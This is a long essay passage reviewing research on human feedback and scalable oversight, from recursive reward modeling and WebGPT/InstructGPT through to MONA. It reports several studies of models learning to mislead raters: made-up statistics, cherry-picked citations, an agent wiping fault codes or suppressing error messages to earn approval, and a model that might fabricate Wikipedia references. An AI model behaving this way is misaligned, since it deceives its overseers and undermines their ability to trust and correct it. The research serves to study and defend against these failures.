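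Leike later defended the assumption about evaluation in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He estimated, for example, that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker support than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can also agree by making the same mistake. Leike acknowledged that evaluation may be much harder when someone has designed the material to mislead. If an AI may have hidden a flaw in code that nobody dares to run, rewriting the code could be easier than finding the flaw.

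### Recursive reward modeling

Users can't judge some outcomes unaided. Leike and colleagues gave the examples of machine code, corporate networks, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take years to appear. For such tasks they proposed recursive reward modeling, which trains a series of agents. The user trains the first agent, $A_1$, on a task she can judge herself. $A_1$ then helps her judge the work of $A_2$, which helps her judge $A_3$, and so on. A helper might summarise data, look up background information, solve part of the problem or interpret the next agent's internal workings. As in Christiano's 2015 review procedure, the user has help when she gives her rating, which should make it better informed. For this to work, each helper's task has to be simpler than the task it helps her judge.

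One example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs.

None of these helpers would catch the disguised copy of an existing novel from MIRI's 2016 agenda, because a copied novel can have an excellent plot and perfect grammar. Leike and colleagues warned more generally that if the user's checklist leaves something out, the agent may optimise it in an undesirable direction. They suggested having one agent draw up the checklist and another look for omissions.

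They compared the scheme to a type of logical formula:

$$\exists x\,\forall y.\ \varphi(x,y)$$

In words, some output $x$ passes the test $\varphi$ for every reply $y$. $A_2$ proposes $x$, $A_1$ responds with a $y$, and the user checks that one pair. If the test is for plagiarism, $x$ is an essay and $A_1$ has to respond with the book the essay copies, if there is one. $A_1$ does the search instead of the user, but the search is no shorter.

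Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would build up from one agent to the next. If each round of training kept 95% of the reliability of the round before, 77% would remain after five rounds. They hoped the process could be made to correct itself, for example by training agents to look for earlier mistakes. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) later modelled such chains as games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. It identified conditions under which the chains succeed and the number of levels that gives them the best chance.

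The agenda doesn't require the user to know what the agent knows. She may give feedback on the reasoning behind an outcome but doesn't have to, and Leike and colleagues expected giving such feedback to be difficult when the agent's workings are hard to interpret. They cited informed oversight as one of the problems most closely related to their own and described it as building systems that help explain outcomes.

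### Dropped or deferred

Someone who read only the 2017 paper could reasonably conclude that Christiano had dropped the requirement for informed approval. The paper aims to solve tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, to let non-experts teach agents, to handle large problems, and to use little feedback. None of these aims concerns how much the human knows. The agent's informal goal is to produce behaviour the human prefers, and the only correction for human error assumes that errors are random. Christiano and colleagues observed that using even fewer judgments would gain little, since labour already cost about as much as computing. For future work they suggested greater efficiency and a wider range of tasks, rather than spending more on each judgment.

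Christiano has since described the work as a first step. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained his reasons for working on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 and said he still stood by them. He expected simple versions of training on human evaluations to run into difficulties and perhaps be unworkable, partly because consequences are hard to evaluate. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes him describing RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems. One of these was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

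The earlier record supports this account, although an account written six years later could make the work look more planned than it was. Christiano had described AI help for overseers in 2015 and named informed oversight as a probable deal-breaker in 2016. OpenAI published the robot-hand failure alongside the results. The 2018 agenda, which shared several authors with the experiments, presented help for evaluators as the way to extend training to tasks that people can't judge alone. The researchers seem to have deferred the requirement that approval be informed, and in the meantime they had a training method that worked without it.

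Christiano also misjudged how long the delay would last. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that he had expected debate and methods that break questions into parts to start working in an interesting way with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was off by "about 2 orders of magnitude", so the models had to be about a hundred times larger. He found this the most compelling argument against the value of his RLHF work, because most of the follow-up research had to wait for better models, and by then other people would probably have developed the basic method anyway.

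Another commenter argued that RLHF was largely responsible for the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and so for a surge of investment in AI. Christiano disagreed and thought that training on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. Either way, developers were selling products trained on people's ratings before anyone had shown how to keep those ratings informed on tasks beyond the raters' ability. As late as October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

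## Rating language models: WebGPT (2021) and InstructGPT (2022)

OpenAI applied the 2017 comparison method to GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, in two projects. WebGPT was a prototype that searched the web and answered questions with quoted sources. InstructGPT followed many kinds of written instructions, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that it was now the default on the company's API, through which customers used its models. In both projects, contractors wrote examples for the model to copy, then compared its outputs. WebGPT's raters could check an answer against passages from web pages, while InstructGPT's raters had only a prompt, several responses and a set of guidelines.

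### Answers with sources attached

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues had the model collect evidence for its raters "to make human evaluation of factual accuracy easier". The model used a text-only browser to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. The system stored each quotation with the title and domain of its page. After browsing, the model wrote a paragraph-length answer based on the quotations. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

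Contractors, most of whom had a university degree, spent about ten minutes on each comparison, compared with a few seconds in 2017. The full procedure was to read each answer with its references, rate how trustworthy the references were, mark how well they supported each claim, and say which answer was more useful overall. For most of the project, every step before the final rating was optional in nine out of ten comparisons.

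Raters had to judge whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to research whether it was true, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. Checking a claim against a given passage is much easier, and raters are more likely to agree. In the final rating, they were to consider unsupported information first, before whether the answer addressed the question.

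A supported claim can still be misleading. Suppose Anna asks WebGPT whether the blue estate's gearbox is reliable. The model reads eight owners' reviews, six describing gearbox failures and two full of praise, and quotes only the two positive ones. A rater could correctly mark every claim in the answer as supported. A true claim can also count as unsupported if it isn't common knowledge and the model found no page that states it.

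The stated purpose of the human feedback was to "directly optimize answer quality", but the system optimized the reward model's prediction of the final rating. Training used none of the raters' other annotations and treated "much better" and "better" as the same. Nakano and colleagues tried having the reward model predict some of the annotations as well, but this didn't make it significantly more accurate. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest predicted rating.

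### What raters preferred

Nakano and colleagues first compared this version's answers with those of people who had used the same browser to answer the same questions. Raters followed the procedure used in training and preferred the model's answers 56% of the time, with ties counting as half.

The second comparison was with the highest-voted Reddit answers, and raters preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so the researchers removed citations and references from the model's answers. They also hired new contractors and gave them much shorter instructions, which asked them to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. These raters therefore had to do research that the training raters could skip, and had no quotations to help them. Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% from the first comparison more meaningful, partly because judging accuracy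 without references often takes expertise.

Both percentages measure approval. To measure truth, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. One answer relied on an unreliable source to claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot, so the researchers didn't directly measure how often the longer answers contained fabrications, and training on those ratings would have done little to discourage the subtle ones.

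### Why sources aren't enough

WebGPT partly follows Christiano's 2016 suggestion that an agent should submit supporting material with its output. Christiano and Beth Barnes proposed the project, according to the paper's acknowledgements. William Saunders, who had written two proposals on informed oversight, was a co-author.

Raters gave WebGPT's answer and its references a single score, so training gave the model little incentive to quote a page that undermined its answer. The references therefore fell short of the fully informative report that MIRI had wanted. A rater can use the quotations to confirm that an answer has some support, but not to find out what the model read and left out. The browsing record would reveal some of this, and Nakano and colleagues noted that people could inspect it, but the rating procedure didn't include reading it. The record also wouldn't show what the model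 had absorbed in its earlier training.

Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references" that raters will find convincing. They expected this to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. In its post announcing WebGPT, OpenAI predicted that citing sources would eventually "not be enough to evaluate factual accuracy".

The WebGPT researchers saw early signs of the problem, because the model usually accepted whatever a question assumed. In a small test, they asked it about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, wording the question about each in sceptical, neutral and affirming ways. Affirming questions, such as one asking why the government faked the moon landing, seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though the sample was too small to be sure. The researchers suggested debate as a remedy. In a debate,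 a second model could earn a reward by showing Anna's rater the six complaints about the gearbox.

A more powerful agent might create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model discovered it by chance. WebGPT's browser could only send searches and follow existing links.

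Later data suggest that people respond to the mere presence of citations. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by AI systems that search the web. Users favoured answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers used AI to classify citations by whether the cited page supported the claim. Users' votes were associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.273) as with supporting ones (0.285). This is a correlation, and heavily cited answers may have other qualities that users like. But if raters reward irrelevant citations, training a model on their votes will make it produce more of them.

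### InstructGPT's labelers

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), including Christiano and Leike, aimed to train models "to act in accordance with the user's intention", including implicit intentions such as that the model should be truthful and harmless. They optimized a reward model's prediction of how hired labelers would rank the responses, combined with a penalty for drifting from the starting model and some continued training on ordinary text. They wrote that this aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and researchers.

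The group consisted of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues chose them by testing how closely they matched the researchers in flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, and how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts. Candidates also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. The criteria did not include expertise in subjects such as medicine or law.

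Each labeler ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the labeler had to guess what someone else wanted, without seeing where the response would be used. Early in the project, the researchers asked whether each output was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Labelers could answer these with the information they had, but the questions covered only some of the ways a response could do harm.

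Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to do. To save money, they collected only one label for most comparisons. In both projects, labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

### Different priorities in training and testing

While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Training for harmlessness would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They left that for later work, because acceptable risk varies between applications and a model might learn to refuse innocent requests.

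Suppose Anna tells the model that her old car was repaired after a crash, and asks for an advert describing it as accident-free. The training priorities favour a response that does as she asks, while the evaluation priorities favour an honest advert.

As an exception, the evaluation guidelines allowed a much more helpful response to rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

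The reward model learned from rankings made under the training priorities. Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

In the main test, labelers compared responses to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). They still preferred it 71% of the time (±4 points) when the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions. Labelers even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

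A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group. The model had therefore learned more than its trainers' quirks. But the second group judged the same kind of text with the same kind of evidence, so they could easily have shared the first group's mistakes.

On tasks where the response should use only the text in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A labeler can check a summary against the original, so approval on these tasks can be well informed. For a question about history or medicine, the labeler would have to know the answer or look it up.

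### Whether guidelines make approval informed

Ouyang and colleagues discussed at length whose preferences their model followed. They shaped the ratings by writing the guidelines and answering labelers' questions in a shared chat room, and customers influenced training through their prompts. Citing Gabriel, they distinguished intentions from revealed and ideal preferences, and said they had aligned the model to inferred user intention "for simplicity". They did not claim that their labelers, customers or researchers were the right people to decide.

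Their procedure was arguably still a form of informed approval. The guidelines let labelers benefit from thinking the researchers had already done, and good guidelines can replace some of the hours of thought that Christiano wanted for Hugh. For example, under the evaluation guidelines, if a user asks why a politician went to jail and the politician never did, a good response corrects the mistake. A labeler working without the guidelines might have preferred a vague, polite answer. Screening also removed people who overlooked sensitive content, and the rule about expertise kept some uninformed ratings out of the data.

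But a labeler can learn from guidelines how much truthfulness matters and still not know whether a response is true. The screening test has a similar weakness, because a candidate could match the researchers' rankings by making the same mistakes. Guidelines can also change a rating without informing the labeler. Because the priorities changed, a labeler who followed the guidelines would rank Anna's dishonest advert first during training and second during evaluation, although she had learned nothing new about the car or the adverts.

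Sensible guidelines can have unintended effects when a reward model learns from the ratings. Labelers had instructions to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. Asked what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

The objection is more convincing for InstructGPT. Its guidelines led raters to more considered judgments about standards, such as how to treat a false premise, but on questions of fact they mostly made elicited approval more consistent. WebGPT gave its raters evidence about the particular answer, which brought them closer to informed approval, although the model being judged had selected that evidence.

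### Experts, checklists and automatic tests

By 2025 and 2026, developers and researchers had several alternatives to ratings from general contractors. For mathematics and programming, a program can compare the model's final answer with a known solution or run its code through tests, so the model can't earn this reward by impressing a rater. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that this approach depends on having a correct answer to check against.

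The check also covers only what the solution or tests specify. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that penalizes spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a simple right-or-wrong reward would miss.

For tasks with no single correct answer, developers can use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. An AI grader decides which criteria a response meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting reward as

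$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader thinks the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Undesirable properties have negative weights. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 for naming the warning signs, 3 for the correct dose and −2 for recommending an unsafe combination of drugs. A response that names the signs, gets the dose wrong and avoids the combination scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If it also contains a dangerous error that the rubric doesn't cover, it still scores 0.7.

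When experts write the criteria, the grader can draw on knowledge that a general contractor may lack. In one *Autorubric* (2026) experiment, each prompt had about seven expert-curated criteria on average, and the AI grading for a whole training run cost about $12. But expert rubrics are scarce in some fields. For medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used AI models to write rubrics from reference answers to approximate expert knowledge. In either case, the grader still has to judge whether a response meets the criteria.

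Experts can also compare responses directly. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. These raters preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. When an answer's citation count rose by one standard deviation relative to the competing answer's, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training also penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

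The users in *Search Arena* had favoured more citations. These users and the researchers judged different questions and systems, so expertise may not fully explain the difference. Hou and colleagues also gave the researchers' comparisons to four AI judges, which could not open the sources. The same increase in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the AI judges and by 1.8 points with the researchers. The AI judges had less evidence about the citations than WebGPT's contractors in 2021, who could read the quoted passages.

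## What changes when raters are rushed or helped

For most of the responses that people rated for WebGPT and InstructGPT, nobody knew the correct verdict, so OpenAI couldn't measure how often its raters were wrong. Other researchers have since used tasks with known answers to count raters' mistakes and test whether the number changed after a model was trained for approval, or when an AI system helped the raters.

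### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to pass off wrong answers as right ones. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, 34 on average.

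The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers to questions about passages. These raters could consult the passage but had only three minutes. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run the code on their own test cases. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected ratings of the model's output before and after RLHF, without telling raters which version they were seeing. Raters earned more money for correct judgments.

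Training barely changed how often the model was correct, but raters approved of its output more often:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Ratings that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, reward from judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
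| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In the second row, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because raters used their full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

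The untrained model's errors had often been easy to spot, for instance when it defended one answer at the start of an argument and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, so raters relied on running a few simple tests, which many of those programs passed. Training had encouraged this by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose that reward because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

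The experiment shows how well brief checks work against a model trained on imperfect rewards other than the raters' hurried judgments. One of the reward models for passages had learned from people who judged without a time limit, and the programming reward was automatic. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled raters far less often. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of time pressure itself, because no group of raters had more time.

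### The dispute over the passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the code caused much of this effect. They had planned to build on the work, but noticed that models trained with its code gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The code cut each passage, usually a story, to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length, and the reward model was given none of the story. When they used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it classified about 87% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question.

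The language model could rarely produce the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it, so training could only reward arguments for sounding convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, used a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't collect new human ratings. They accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in normal practice.

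The programming task had milder versions of the same faults. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs that are hard to read. In the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

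Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that popular training software often shortens inputs. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check a long document. On that reading, the story task is an extreme test of uninformed approval, in which neither the model nor its judge could usually identify the right answer. It is weak evidence about what happens when developers give both the full text. The programming result is more convincing because a hurried person who runs two or three easy tests will miss the same bugs that the reward did not detect.

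### Seeing only part of what happened

More time doesn't help a rater with events she never sees. A situation is partially observable when different events would look the same to the person judging. Lang and colleagues assume that such a person averages over the possibilities:

$$\hat G(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

Here $o$ is what the rater observes, $G(s)$ is how much she would value the events $s$ if she knew about them, and $B(s\mid o)$ is how likely she thinks they are given $o$. Standard RLHF learns her estimate of the value, $\hat G$, and treats it as the real value $G$.

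Suppose Anna buys the grey hatchback and leaves an AI agent to look after it. She sees the garage bills and the dashboard, but not the fault codes in the car's computer. When a fault occurs, the agent can pay £300 for a repair, or wipe the code so that no warning light comes on. Anna values a month with no fault and no bill at 10, a month with a repair at 6, and a month with a hidden fault at 0. If she sees neither a light nor a bill, she thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing went wrong and a 20% chance that the agent hid a fault. She then gives these ratings:

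$$\text{fix the fault: } 6$$

$$\text{hide the fault: } 0.8\times 10+0.2\times 0=8$$

Hiding the fault earns more approval than fixing it, so training teaches the agent to wipe the code.

Being more suspicious won't solve Anna's problem. If she thought there was a 50% chance of a hidden fault, a month without a light or a bill would earn 5, and the agent would pay for repairs. But a month with no faults would also earn 5, so the agent would do better to order an unnecessary £300 repair. Below 40% suspicion, the agent hides faults, and above 40% it wastes money to prove that it isn't hiding any. Lang and colleagues call these failures "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification".

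In the paper's example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation is worth 11, a failure the user sees is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −5, and not trying is worth 1. If the user sees no message, she thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried, so she rates a hidden failure at −2. With a 50% chance of success, suppressing errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 on average and reporting them 3.5. The true values are 3 and 3.5, so the agent learns to suppress errors when it should report them. If the installation is unlikely enough to succeed, standard RLHF doesn't lead to the best behaviour however strongly the user suspects a hidden failure.

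Lang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, with a formula in place of a human rater. They also gave the learning system the simulated person's exact beliefs. The agent then behaved optimally in three of four test cases, one of them by luck, but it still suppressed errors in the case above. The simulations show that the incentive exists, but they don't measure how often real raters create it.

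Anna could avoid both failures by reading the fault codes. Hindsight feedback, in which people rate an action after seeing its real or simulated results, would help only if the car broke down before she gave her rating.

### Critics that point out flaws

After his 2017 proposals on informed oversight, William Saunders worked at OpenAI on AI assistance for raters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write critiques, short comments that each describe a flaw in a text. The researchers then asked people to list the flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt or edit them.

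People with help listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time per flaw. For a harder test, the researchers asked people to write subtly misleading summaries. Readers with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without help.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of those from assisted readers and 73% of those from unassisted readers, so the help hardly changed the proportion that were invalid. But assisted readers made more criticisms of both kinds. Per hundred summaries, they made about 96 valid criticisms instead of 62, and about 39 invalid ones instead of 23. A reader who marks down a summary for a flaw it doesn't have is also giving an uninformed rating.

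McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, then rated critiques of that code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell whether a critique had found them, so their approval was informed on a task where they would otherwise have struggled. When the researchers left out the planted bugs, contractors agreed with each other less and the resulting critics were worse.

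CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who edited a CriticGPT critique wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer trivial or imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did, but more than contractors working alone.

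These false alarms come partly from trying to catch more bugs. The researchers could make CriticGPT write longer critiques, which mentioned more real problems but also more invented ones. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data, because testing this would have required running the full training process separately for each setting.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the example with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" examples without critiques did so in 6% of cases. This difference overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only examples the critic had flagged. Still, the first raters had missed errors in real training data, and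 most of these examples weren't code.

### Help that passes on mistakes

Critiques work well for flaws that a rater can confirm once someone points them out. Many judgments can't be confirmed that way, and a rater who can't check the helper's claim may defer to it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report two studies of this problem in *Confirmation bias*. In one, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but gave no advantage overall. In the other study, people researched the AI's answers online, and some also received its guidance on how to check them. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

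Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew themselves and deferring to the model on the rest. If so, the method will help less as models learn the things that only people know now.

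People can improve an AI's accuracy by reviewing the cases where it is unsure. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's AI model. The AI checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the majority verdict of unassisted raters was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the checker's search results and evidence, without its verdict, raised it to 91.3%.

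As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore need replacing after a few weeks.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and least encouraging of these studies. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and took the most common answer among three raters. Some raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, with reasons for each. Others worked with Gemini, which split the question into parts, answered the parts where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

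Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. The changes were much larger once Shi and colleagues separated the questions that each AI had answered correctly from those it had got wrong:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Raters' accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

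Where the AI was right, help raised accuracy by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. With help, raters corrected about 280 of Sonnet's roughly 1,370 errors, down from about 500 without it, and gave about 190 more correct answers where Sonnet was right. For oversight, the loss outweighs the gain. If developers trained Sonnet on these ratings, the lost corrections would be the ones it could have learned from, and raters would reward those mistakes instead.

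Help also made raters worse at recognising unsafe plans. Unassisted groups identified 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Offering alternatives to the AI's preferred answer did little good. On the questions about lying, some raters chose from a list of answers without seeing which one the AI preferred. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong and another on the list was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time.

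Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so some of the gap may come from differences between the groups other than the help. The helpers also worked without web search, while the comparison models could search on the factual questions. The researchers found that longer working times didn't reliably make raters more accurate either, which suggests that slowing raters down won't be enough alone.

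### How far this supports the 2015 hope

Christiano hoped that explanations from AI assistants would let an overseer judge as well as the assistants could. The experiments support only the narrower claim that assistants make approval better informed about flaws that they can point to and the rater can check. For other flaws, the assistants' judgment may replace the rater's.

Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write summaries, to say whether a summary had a flaw, and to describe the flaw, so it could draw on the same knowledge for all three tasks. It was worse at describing flaws than at detecting them, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models. An overseer who relied on such a model's explanations would be less well informed than the model itself. These were 2022 models, and the gap may have changed since.

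There is less evidence that people can use the explanations to perform as well as the AI helping them. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT were more precise than CriticGPT alone, but not more thorough. Jain and colleagues beat the AI checker by giving people only the sentences that were hardest for it. Raters in Shi and colleagues' study were right 61.7% of the time with Sonnet's help, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

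None of these studies tested Christiano's full review procedure, in which an overseer could call on any number of helpers. Most of the raters were contractors or online recruits who got a single kind of help. A trained overseer with several competing helpers might do much better. But the helpers in these studies had no reason to mislead anyone, whereas Christiano needed a procedure that would still work against an agent searching for weaknesses in it.

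The studies also didn't train a model on the assisted judgments to see whether it behaved better than one trained on unassisted ratings. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a complete training scheme of this kind, called approval-based amplification, in a 2020 overview of alignment proposals. In this scheme, a model learns to take the actions that a person would approve of after consulting copies of the model itself. As the model improves, so does the help, and the person can judge harder actions. But if people adopt the helper's mistakes, as the raters in Shi and colleagues' study seem to have done, each round of training could reinforce those mistakes.

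McAleese and colleagues assumed that if contractors caught more bugs, models trained on their ratings would write better code, but warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own and make the training worse. They wrote that the ideal test would train one model with critics helping the raters and another without, then compare the code each produced. They didn't run it because of the expense.

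## Judging by foresight or by hindsight: two training methods from 2025

In 2014 Christiano let the imagined Hugh use hindsight, but his early posts left open whether an informed rater should know how an action turned out. Foresight approval is a rating of how useful an action looks in advance, while hindsight feedback is a rating given once the outcome is known. Knowing the outcome seems bound to make a rating better informed. Anna, for example, would judge the blue estate more accurately after driving it for a winter. Two papers from January 2025 disagree about whether developers should train AI systems on hindsight feedback.

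### Leaving the foresight to the overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues for judging by foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The paper cites Christiano's approval-directed agents as having a similar aim. In the comments on a blog post of the same name by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one team member says he got the idea from Christiano or his posts.

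An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects to follow:

$$\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\Big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r_j$ is the reward at a later step $j$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. MONA removes the sum and puts the overseer's approval in its place:

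$$\arg\max_{a}\big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\big)$$

The immediate reward is $r^I$, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The agent can still learn long plans, but training reinforces a step only if it brings immediate reward or the overseer expects it to help later.

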